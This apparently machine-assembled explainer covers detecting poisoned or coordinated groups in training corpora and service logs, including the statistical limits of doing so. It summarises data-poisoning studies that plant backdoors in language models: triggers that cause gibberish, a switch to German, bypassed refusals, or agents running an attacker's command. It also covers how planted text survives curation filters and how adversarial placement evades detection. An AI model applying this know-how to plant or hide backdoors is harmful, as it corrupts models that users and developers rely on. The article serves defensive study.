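# Detecting poisoned or coordinated groups hidden in large training and log streams

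## What is a hidden coordinated group in a data stream?

A hidden coordinated group is a set of items in a large dataset that share a cause or purpose but have no label identifying them as a group. The items may be documents, user accounts, network requests or instrument readings. Security teams look for such groups in network traffic, and physicists look for them in records of particle collisions. Companies that build large language models look for them in their training text and service logs. The group usually makes up a tiny share of the data, and its members often look like the rest of the data.

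Training data can contain a hidden coordinated group. Developers train language models on text gathered mostly from the public web, in quantities too large for people to check. Someone who wants to change the finished model can plant text there, and each planted item is called a poisoned example. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt every size, up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a fixed string of characters, then several hundred random tokens (word fragments). The trained models wrote normally until the string appeared in their input, then produced gibberish. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen phrase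 or feature, called the trigger, is in the input. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern" in its glossary and uses "data poisoning" for any attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data.

The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion in the largest model's training set. As a round-number example, 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion is one in four million. An attacker can plant them without access to the developer's systems. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that bots would need to comment on between 100,000 and a million web pages for 250 of them to survive collection and filtering.

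The other example is a network of accounts that one operator runs inside a service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access to the company's Claude models. By Anthropic's own count from its logs, one of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. Its operator mixed distillation traffic, which is used to train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, with unrelated customer requests. Many of the accounts would look like ordinary customers if examined one at a time.

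### Streams, passes and memory

Both the corpus and the log are streams, meaning that an algorithm reads them item by item because they are too large to keep in full. The stream has n items, of which k belong to the hidden group. A pass is one complete reading of the stream, and the algorithm is allowed P passes. A developer can make several passes over a stored corpus if there is enough computing power, but a live log may permit only one, since the service may not keep the raw requests. The memory s is the number of bits that the algorithm may carry from one item to the next.

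Theorists usually treat detecting a hidden group as a choice between two cases. *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures* (Garg, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the data is a table of n rows. In the first case, every row comes from the background, which is the distribution of the data when no group is present. In the second, k randomly chosen rows follow a different distribution in some of their columns. The algorithm reads the rows one after another and must decide which case holds.

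A still simpler case shows that an algorithm with less memory needs more copies to detect a hidden group. *Streaming Lower Bounds and Asymmetric Set-Disjointness* (2023) studies the "needle problem", in which the background items are drawn at random from a range so wide that they almost never repeat, and the hidden group is a single value, the needle, that recurs at random positions. An algorithm that stores the whole stream detects the needle on its second appearance. An algorithm that stores only the previous item detects it only when two copies are adjacent, and in a stream of a million items the needle would have to appear about a thousand times before that became likely.

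### How a group differs from an outlier

Most anomaly detection methods look for single unusual items. The review *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) repeats a standard division of anomalies into point, contextual and collective ones. A point anomaly is unusual by itself, and a contextual anomaly is unusual only in its setting, such as frost in July. A collective anomaly is a set of observations that is unusual as a whole, although each observation is normal. For example, a faulty sensor may report the same valid temperature several times in a row. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Graphs* (2024) gives coordinated bot accounts on social media as another example of a collective anomaly.

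A group can also consist of outliers, which makes it much easier to detect, as *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection* (2014) points out. The gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues are closer to this easier kind, since a reader who saw one would notice something wrong. But a method that only collects strange points will miss a group whose members are all normal. Graf and colleagues also tested poison that reads like ordinary opinion, such as short passages that favour Boeing over Airbus on safety or cost, and nobody would remove one such passage from a corpus. Likewise, Anthropic prints an approximation of a prompt from the distillation traffic that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and ground its findings in real data, which any customer might send. The company became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds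 of accounts.

A group can be improbable even when each of its members looks ordinary. Suppose an odd three-word phrase occurs by chance in one of every ten million documents. A corpus of a billion documents should then contain about 100 with the phrase, give or take about 10. If an attacker uses the phrase as a trigger in 250 more documents, the count rises to about 350. Any one of these documents is unremarkable, because about 100 clean documents contain the phrase too, but the total exceeds the expected count by 25 times the typical chance fluctuation.

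### Detection, recovery and attribution

The count of 350 is enough for detection (deciding whether a group is present) but not for recovery (identifying its members). About 250 of the 350 documents are poisoned, and the count doesn't distinguish them from the other 100. Recovery is generally at least as hard as detection, because an algorithm that can identify a group's members can also detect the group.

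How much recovery a searcher needs depends on how much harm a mistake does. The developer of a language model can delete all 350 documents with little harm, since only 100 clean ones out of a billion are lost. A company that closes 350 accounts to remove 250 loses 100 legitimate customers. Partial recovery can also be useful. In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues saw no successful backdoor with only 100 poisoned documents, so a filter that found most of the 250 might have been enough to prevent one.

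Attribution, or identifying who is behind the group, requires other evidence. DiResta (2026) spent years analysing removed networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, she writes that platforms can see internet addresses, login patterns and device information, which might give Twitter confidence that a network operated from China but did not always establish who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. In late August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy. Even a complete list of the 200,000 accounts would not show whether those 200 worked for the same client as the rest, or for any client.

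The proxy network in Anthropic's logs raises the same difficulty, since one operator's accounts carried the traffic of many customers. Accounts can share an operator without sharing a purpose, so a searcher has to decide which defines the group. Anthropic attributed the three distillation campaigns to named Chinese laboratories using internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Poisoned documents scraped from web pages come with little of this evidence, so a developer may find them and never learn who wrote them.

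### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a developer runs a detector on every document separately. It catches 99% of poisoned documents, and its false positive rate, the share of clean documents it wrongly flags, is 0.1%. In the corpus of a billion, it flags about 247 of the 250 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so roughly one flag in 4,000 is correct.

In symbols, with a catch rate r and a false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is rk / (rk + f(n − k)). When k is tiny beside n, the second term in the denominator swamps the first, and improving r from 99% to 100% changes almost nothing. Only f matters much:

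| False positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | about 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | about 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | about 1 in 5 |
| 1 in 4 million | 250 | about half |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is its limiting factor. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test for it. In his example, if one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99% of the time, a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Poisoned documents in the billion-document corpus are 400 times rarer than that disease.

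Working detectors fall far short of the bottom rows of the table. Two decades after Axelsson, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most intrusion detectors of the kind he discussed still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. Recent tools for poisoned text can do worse. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that screens the handful of documents a model looks up before answering a question, and raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across them. It wrongly flagged 13.2% of clean questions in its balanced setting and 7.7% in a stricter one. On 17 clean questions picked because several honest documents supported the same answer, the false alarm rate in the balanced setting was 39%. The sample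 is small, but the rate is high because honest sources that agree look much like a coordinated group. The tool was built to screen a few documents quickly, not to clean a corpus, and its false alarm rates are far too high for that larger job.

Accuracy, the share of all items that a detector classifies correctly, is a misleading measure here. A program that never flags anything is 99.999975% accurate on this corpus, while the detector above, which finds nearly all the poison, is only 99.9% accurate. For rare events, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, here about 0.025%, and recall is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, here 99%.

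A precision of 0.025% is probably too low for acting on accounts, since no company can suspend thousands of customers for each culprit. It may be enough for filtering a corpus. Deleting every flagged document would remove 0.1% of the data and nearly all the poison, provided that the detector performs as described on previously unseen poison.

The calculation also assumes that the detector judges every item alone, which ignores what the group's items have in common. If the detector's mistakes were unrelated to the odd phrase, it would flag on average 0.1 of the 100 clean documents that contain the phrase. The phrase would then appear about 247 times among the million flagged documents, though it would hardly ever appear there by chance. A weak test on single items, followed by a search for what the flagged items have in common, can therefore succeed where either step alone fails. However,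 the detector's mistakes may be related to the phrase, because a detector of strange text may be especially likely to flag clean documents that contain a strange phrase.

### What makes a group hard to find

Three things decide the difficulty: how large the group is, whether the searcher knows what its members share, and who chose where they went.

A group's size matters relative to the background noise, which the length of the stream predicts poorly. The 250 extra documents stood out because the phrase was rare. If the attacker had used a phrase that occurs in 1% of documents, about ten million documents in the corpus would contain it. That count would vary by about 3,000 by chance, so 250 more would not stand out.

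A searcher who knows the phrase can count it with one counter in one pass, but a searcher who doesn't has to track every phrase at once. That takes a great deal of memory and will turn up many phrases that are unexpectedly common for innocent reasons, such as a news event or a legal notice copied across thousands of websites. Similarly, if the company already knows one payment card that the network uses, it can look up every account that paid with it. Without that lead, it has to compare accounts on everything it records about them.

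Hidden groups also differ in how they are placed in the data. Souly and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents uniformly at random through the training data in their main experiments, and Garg and colleagues assume in their basic model that chance picks both the members and the features they share. Much of the theory relies on this assumption, called random planting. In adversarial placement, someone who has seen the background chooses the members, the shared features or the timing to make the search fail. The attacker in the last example did this by picking a common phrase. According to Anthropic, the laboratory Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. An adaptive adversary also watches what the detector does and changes later items in response. For example, when Anthropic closes an account in one of the proxy networks,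 the operator opens another.

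## How few poisoned examples are enough to change a model?

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general corpus, typically assumed a fixed share such as 0.1%. On that assumption, an attack gets harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 0.1% of the text would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used, but they needed only 250.

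### The pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be optimal. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount, to see whether more clean data would weaken the attack on a model of fixed size. The datasets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset size, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

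The team measured the backdoor with perplexity, which is higher when a text's tokens are harder to predict from the ones before them. At a perplexity of 50, each token is about as hard to guess as one pick from 50 equally likely options. The team had the model continue 300 test prompts, each with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. If the trigger raised the average by more than 50, the text had noticeably broken down.

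The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens, more than 20 times their share for the largest model, but the largest was no better protected. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on about the same number of poisoned documents.

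The runs cannot show that the required number is exactly constant, because the team tested no counts between 100 and 250. If the true threshold rose from 110 documents on the smallest dataset to 240 on the largest, the pattern of failures and successes would have been the same. The threshold would then be growing roughly as the fifth root of the dataset's size, and a corpus a hundred times larger than the largest one tested would need about 600 poisoned documents. The similar timing across sizes suggests that the real growth is slower. Even at the fifth-root rate, the poisoned share would shrink almost as fast as the corpus grew.

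### Density, order and decay

Full training runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues did their finer tests by resuming the training of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a published halfway checkpoint. They planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of outputs that switch when the trigger is present.

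A model learns from batches, groups of examples it processes before each update to its parameters. The team varied the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch arrived (every step, every second step or every fifth). The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, yet the attack succeeded at similar rates in runs that had processed the same number of poisoned samples.

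As a partial exception, the model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor when more of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate parameter updates on poisoned data matters as well as the number of samples. When they trained the model on batches made entirely of poison, it took four batches, or about 4,000 samples, to produce a strong backdoor, whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. An attacker who scatters text across the web would rarely get two poisoned documents into one batch, so the lower sample counts are the relevant ones for a corpus.

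Further training on clean data weakened the German backdoor slowly. The team took three poisoned versions of the model, each with a backdoor success rate near 100%, and trained them for at least 1,700 more steps on clean data. The success rate fell in all three, but at different speeds, and one that fell faster than another at first had the higher rate after 3,000 steps. The team declined to state a rule from only three cases. Clean training may eventually remove a backdoor, but developers can't yet predict how long that would take.

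Ordinary testing gives little warning. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and usually more carefully chosen dataset. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

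They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. For the German backdoor, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these runs, in which n is the size of the fine-tuning set and k the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Each added poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which pushes the success rate towards 1. Solving for k, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, shows that it grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. By this formula, if n rises from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs about five more poisoned ones, whatever the target success rate. The formula the researchers fitted to the Pythia runs does not contain n. They warn that other formulas would fit the same range about as well, so neither formula is safe to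 extend far beyond that range.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. The learning rate sets how much the model changes at each update. When the team lowered the learning rate multiplier from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first and a long stretch of clean fine-tuning followed, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero.

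Corrective training also weakened the backdoors in these tests. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor to below 30%, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does might not think to include them.

Many smaller demonstrations test only one mixture of clean and poisoned data, so they can't show whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) added about 100 mislabelled alerts to a set of 1,000 security alerts. The two models they trained on this data dismissed every malicious alert from one chosen user. The poison was about 9% of the data, so the test doesn't show whether 100 examples would be enough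 among 100,000.

### When the clean data matters

In some settings, the amount of clean data does change the outcome. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a kind of fine-tuning poison whose success varied with the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a poison that grew stronger as it was diluted.

In one experiment, researchers had the open model Qwen3-8B write lists of numbers while instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but each request included the name Michael, which served as the trigger. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists, whose requests contained another name or no name, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael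 and to none that mentioned other names. Neither extra training time nor the number of poisoned lists explained the change. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model, in which a is the effect attributed to the task (writing number lists) and b is the effect attributed to the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example contains both, so these examples determine only the sum a + b, and training tends to assign the effect to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger and show no German, which forces a towards zero and leaves b to account for the whole effect.

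Poisoning still required a minimum number of examples. In another of their experiments, 600 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones made Google's Gemma-3-4b-it adopt a hidden nineteenth-century persona in 77% of answers when the trigger was present. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total, it did so in 8%.

These results are more consistent with those of Souly and colleagues than they first appear. The Llama fine-tuning sets always included, for every poisoned example, a harmful request without the trigger followed by a refusal, so they already contained the contrast. In pretraining, the rest of the corpus presumably supplies it. A developer who pulls out a suspicious group of examples and trains a small model on them alone may therefore see nothing, although the same examples would plant a backdoor as part of the full dataset.

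The poisoned share also matters when the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured the rise in a model's perplexity on clean text and found that it follows a power law, Cε^a, in the poisoned share ε. A standard argument predicts a = 2. Poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best solution the loss rises with the square of that distance, so doubling the share should quadruple the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, which they attribute to rare but informative examples in natural data. They used larger shares than backdoor studies because general damage takes more poison than a narrow backdoor.

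### Harder behaviours and larger models

Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviours: gibberish, a change of language and, in fine-tuning, compliance with requests that the model would otherwise refuse. They say they did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether a more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples. Nobody appears to have published a replication that trains a model of more than 13 billion parameters from scratch.

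*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier study, addresses both untested questions. The researchers targeted agents, models that can run commands on a user's computer, with a backdoor that made them issue a command chosen by the attacker when the trigger appeared. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, poisoned only the pretraining data, and then put every model through clean post-training. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

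With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model when the trigger was ordinary text that came up naturally in the user's request. When the trigger was a rare string, the figure was 10.5%, and three runs with different seeds ranged from 3.8% to 20%. For single attempts, the two averages were 50.9% and 1.8%. The team then lowered the amount of poison for the rare string, using one run at each level:

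| Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The last two figures are in the wrong order, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise in single runs. Even 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, barely worked here. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour, measured before post-training. Hu and colleagues changed both the behaviour and the clean training afterwards, so their results do not show how much each contributed to the extra difficulty.

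These results also don't settle whether this harder attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. They do suggest that larger models are at greater risk. With the ordinary-text trigger and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Commercial models are much larger than any of these, and whether the trend continues at their scale is an open question.

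### How much planted text survives curation

These counts refer to documents already in the training data. Developers discard most of the text they collect from the web, so part of any planted text is lost before training. Graf and colleagues measured how much is lost when the text is planted in public web comments. They simulated planting comments on archived pages, then ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus.

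| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Pages that have public comments at all | 3.4% |
| Comments still present after text extraction | 71.9% |
| Pages that pass rule-based filters (length, symbols, repetition) | 28.8% |
| Of those, pages that pass the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Of those, pages that pass the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | about 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant, so the filters treated planted text much like any other comment. The end-to-end figure of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%.

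Removing duplicates did not change the result. The filter compares whole documents, and a planted comment is a short passage on an otherwise unique page, so two pages with similar comments would probably not count as duplicates. To catch repeated planted text, a defender has to compare passages.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web text in cleaner prose before training on it. This is a useful defence against strange-looking poison but a weak one against poison that reads like opinion. When Graf and colleagues tried it, gibberish of the kind that Souly and colleagues used survived in 1.2% of documents, while plain claims that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3%.

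These estimates are for one pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. Graf and colleagues also note that they may have overestimated how many pages an outsider could post to.

### A fixed group in a growing stream

A detector that screens a corpus for a simple backdoor must look for a group whose size k stays about the same as the number of documents n grows. If a developer expands the corpus from 1 billion documents to 10 billion, the 250 poisoned ones go from one in 4 million to one in 40 million. By the base-rate calculation, the false positive rate must then fall tenfold to keep the flags as reliable as before. Training a bigger model on the larger corpus does not protect against the backdoor.

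The share of poisoned documents a filter must catch depends on how many the attacker planted. If 100 poisoned documents are harmless, as in the pretraining runs, a filter must catch a fraction 1 − 100/k of a group of k documents. That is 60% for 250 documents, 96% for 2,500 and 99.6% for 25,000. The developer doesn't know k, and so doesn't know what share the filter must catch. The safe level of 100 is also uncertain, because Souly and colleagues established it for one gibberish backdoor, and their fine-tuning runs showed that the learning rate alone can change the required number more than fourfold.

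A more ambitious attack may be easier to find. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, which came to half a million documents with a common purpose, and a group that large leaves far more evidence in the corpus than 250 documents do. But their attack also occasionally succeeded with 2,500 documents, and an attacker who can try it on many users many times may accept a low success rate. A search only for large groups would miss that attacker.

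## How large must a group be before it can be told from chance?

Even a detector with unlimited memory and computing time will miss some groups, because clean data contain suspicious-looking items by chance. In the simplest version of the problem, the detector gives every item a suspicion score. Clean scores follow a normal distribution, and the scores of the k hidden members follow the same distribution shifted up by a fixed number of standard deviations. With a shift of 2, the average member outscores about 98% of clean items, but in a corpus of a billion documents, more than 20 million clean ones still score higher.

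### The detection boundary

The statistician Yuri Ingster worked out the smallest shift that any test can detect, and Jiashun Jin later found it independently, as *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) recounts. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, gave a practical test that reaches it, so the result carries all three names. A group much larger than √n can show up in the plain average of the scores. For smaller groups, the smallest detectable shift is (with ln the natural logarithm):

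- √(2 ln(√n / k)), if k lies between the fourth root of n and √n
- √(2 ln n) − √(2 ln k), if k is smaller than the fourth root of n

For a billion documents, √n is about 31,600 and the fourth root of n is about 178. A group of 250 lies between them, so the first formula applies and gives a shift of 3.11. If the corpus grows to 10 billion documents and the group stays at 250, the shift rises only to 3.46.

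Identifying a group's members takes a larger shift than detecting that the group exists. A searcher can name a useful part of the group with few false accusations once the shift exceeds √(2 ln(n/k)), which is 5.51 here. At a shift of √(2 ln n), or 6.44, the average member's score equals the estimated highest clean score, so about half the members stand out individually.

These formulas describe the limit as n goes to infinity, and Donoho and Jin warn that close to the boundary the required samples can be enormous. The figures can be checked at a billion scores with the normal curve, which predicts that about 19 clean scores should exceed 5.5 by chance, give or take 4.

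| Shift | Members above 5.5 (of 250) | Clean items above 5.5 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 | 19 | 10% |
| 4.0 | 17 | 19 | 47% |
| 5.5 | 125 | 19 | 87% |
| 6.4 | 204 | 19 | 91% |

At a shift of 3.1, two extra high scores can't be told from chance variation, and other cutoffs do no better. Detection in practice needs a shift nearer 4, where the 17 extra scores are almost four times the usual fluctuation. Even then, about half the flags are wrong and the searcher misses 93% of the group. The figure of 5.5 for partial recovery is still about right. Identifying all 250 members would take a shift of nearly 9, because the lowest-scoring member of such a group typically falls 2.7 below the group's average.

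A developer who only wants a safe corpus could disarm an attack without being able to show that there was one. Suppose the shift is 3.25, which is too small for reliable detection. Deleting every document that scores above 3 would remove about 60% of the poisoned documents and 0.13% of the clean ones. That would leave 100 of the 250 poisoned documents, the number that failed to plant a backdoor in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues.

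### Higher criticism

The table uses a cutoff of 5.5, but a searcher who doesn't know the group's size or shift can't tell which cutoff to use. Setting the cutoff equal to the shift works poorly. With a shift of 4, a cutoff of 4 catches 125 members, but it also catches about 31,700 clean items, and that count varies by 178. A cutoff of 5.5 catches only 17 members, but the clean count varies by only 4. Donoho and Jin show that the best cutoff is about twice the shift for small shifts and near the highest clean scores for larger ones.

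Their test, higher criticism, tries all the cutoffs. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising, and Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5% level to every level. The test has four steps:

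1. Convert each score to a p-value, the chance that a clean item would score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. For the i-th smallest, p, compare the observed share i/n with the expected share p, by computing √n (i/n − p) / √(p(1 − p)).
4. Take the largest result over the smaller half of the p-values, and report a group if it exceeds a critical value.

In the limit of large n, higher criticism detects every group that the best test could detect if it were given k and the shift. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) describe a simulation in which they raised 1,000 scores in a million by about 2. Over 100 runs, the test's values with this group were well separated from those without it.

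The test works less well on weaker groups. By the formula, any fixed multiple of √(ln n) is a large enough shift when k equals √n. But Donoho and Jin calculate in their 2004 paper that if 100,000 scores in 10 billion moved up by 1.5, the excess at the best cutoff would be about 2.3 standard fluctuations, while higher criticism reaches about 2.5 on clean data. The smallest p-values also make the test erratic, because one extreme score can dominate it. They therefore recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n, which lowers the critical value for a 1% false alarm rate from about 10 to about 4.

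A simpler test looks only at the highest score. For 250 documents in a billion, its theoretical boundary is almost the same as that of higher criticism (3.115 against 3.111), so the extra work of higher criticism gains little. The gap is wider for 20,000 items in a billion, where the boundary is 1.99 for the highest score and 0.96 for higher criticism.

### When nobody knows what the members share

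Scoring items for suspicion requires knowing what suspicious items look like. When the only evidence of a group is that its members resemble one another, theorists model the search as the planted clique problem. Each of n items is a point, and a separate coin flip decides whether each pair of points is linked. Then k points are chosen at random and any missing links between them are added, which makes them a clique, a set in which every pair is linked. The searcher sees only the links. Garg and colleagues study a related problem, at least as hard, in which k rows of a table share k unknown features.

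Cliques also arise by chance, but only up to a size of about 2 log₂ n among n items, which is 60 for a billion items. (Counting the expected number of cliques more exactly gives 52.) A planted clique of more than 60 items would be the largest in the graph, so examining every set of 60 items would find it. However, a billion items contain about 10^458 such sets, which is far too many to examine.

All known polynomial-time algorithms, whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of n, need k to be around √n or more. A clique of 250, the number of poisoned documents, would be well above 60 and far below 31,600, so it would be plainly present in the data, but no known polynomial-time algorithm would find it.

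The simplest efficient method is to count each point's links. *How to hide a clique?* (Feige and Grinberg, 2020), which also studies cliques placed by an adversary, credits the idea to Kučera. A clean point has about n/2 links, with a standard deviation of √n/2. A member of a clique of size k gains about k/2 links, because about half of its links to the other members would have existed anyway. The count therefore works as a suspicion score that is k/√n standard deviations higher for clique members. For 250 items in a billion, that shift is 0.008, which is too small to be useful. A typical member stands out only when the shift reaches about √(2 ln n), which takes roughly 200,000 members in a billion. Detecting that a clique exists takes fewer members, since a clique of 2√n, or about 63,000, raises the total number of links by nearly three standard deviations.

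The spectral method, from Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, uses all the links together. The searcher makes a table with a row and a column for each item, and writes +1 where two items are linked and −1 where they are not. The searcher then gives every item a weight and multiplies the table by the list of weights. Each item's new weight is the total weight of the items linked to it, minus the total weight of the others. In a purely random graph the pluses and minuses mostly cancel, so any list of weights grows by a factor of at most about 2√n. A list with equal weights on the clique members and zero elsewhere grows by a factor of at least about k, because the links among members are all +1.

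The searcher doesn't know that list, but can start from random weights and multiply repeatedly until the fastest-growing part dominates. If the clique is large enough, the items with the largest final weights are mostly its members, and the searcher then keeps the items linked to most of those items. The effects of the noise and the clique partly reinforce each other, so the largest growth factor reveals a clique of about √n members or more, even though noise alone can produce a growth factor of 2√n.

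Later methods lowered the required size further, but only by constant factors. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) credits Deshpande and Montanari with an algorithm that finds cliques of 0.61√n in about n² steps. Kunisky and Mao's own algorithm finds cliques of 0.33√n, or about 10,500 items in a billion, in about n^2.37 steps. Finding cliques of 0.076√n, or 2,400 items, takes about n^4.2 steps. That is still polynomial time, but for a billion items it comes to roughly 10^38 steps, which is too many to be practical.

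Some of these methods guess a few members and keep only the points linked to all of them. Each correct guess halves the background and keeps the rest of the clique. A searcher who already had 14 members of a 250-item clique could cut the billion items to about 61,000, whose square root is 247. The clique would then be within reach of the efficient methods, which is why a single lead on a network of accounts is so useful.

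### Is the hard range really hard?

The planted clique conjecture is that efficient algorithms fail when k is between 2 log₂ n and n^(1/2 − ε), for any fixed ε above zero. Nobody has proved it, but the evidence for it is decades of failed attempts to find an efficient algorithm that works in this range, along with proofs that particular families of algorithms fail. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys one such family, the low-degree polynomials, which are sums of products of a few data entries. For example, the number of triangles in a graph is a polynomial of degree 3. These polynomials provably fail when k is far below √n, and they can approximate many of the best known methods, including many spectral ones.

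The failure of low-degree polynomials does not always mean that every efficient algorithm will fail, though researchers often treat it as a sign of this. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) gave a counterexample to one version of this rule, and Mao's *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) disproved the standard version for polynomial-time algorithms. Both results use specially built distributions, and neither gives a faster way to find a planted clique. They weaken one argument for the planted clique conjecture, but the long record of failed attempts to find a faster algorithm still supports it.

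The gap between when detection is possible and when it is efficiently computable also depends on the group's shape. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) finds a gap for cliques and for thick cycles and paths, assuming a hardness conjecture. It finds none for stars, in which one point links to many others, so an efficient test can detect a star whenever any test can. A star is still no easier to find than a clique on the same accounts, because the clique contains all the star's links and many more. Having many groups helps, but the number needed can be large. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (2026) conjectures that t separate cliques of size k become efficiently detectable when tk² reaches about n. With groups of 250 in a billion items, that would take 16,000 groups.

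### What carries over to real data

Both models assume that the background is known and that clean items are independent, but real corpora and logs satisfy neither assumption. Errors about the background matter most in the tail, which is where the evidence is. If the true standard deviation of clean scores is 5% larger than the searcher thinks, about 81 clean documents in the billion will score above 5.5, rather than the expected 19. The 62 extra documents are more than three times what a real group of 250 with a shift of 4 would add, so higher criticism would falsely detect a group.

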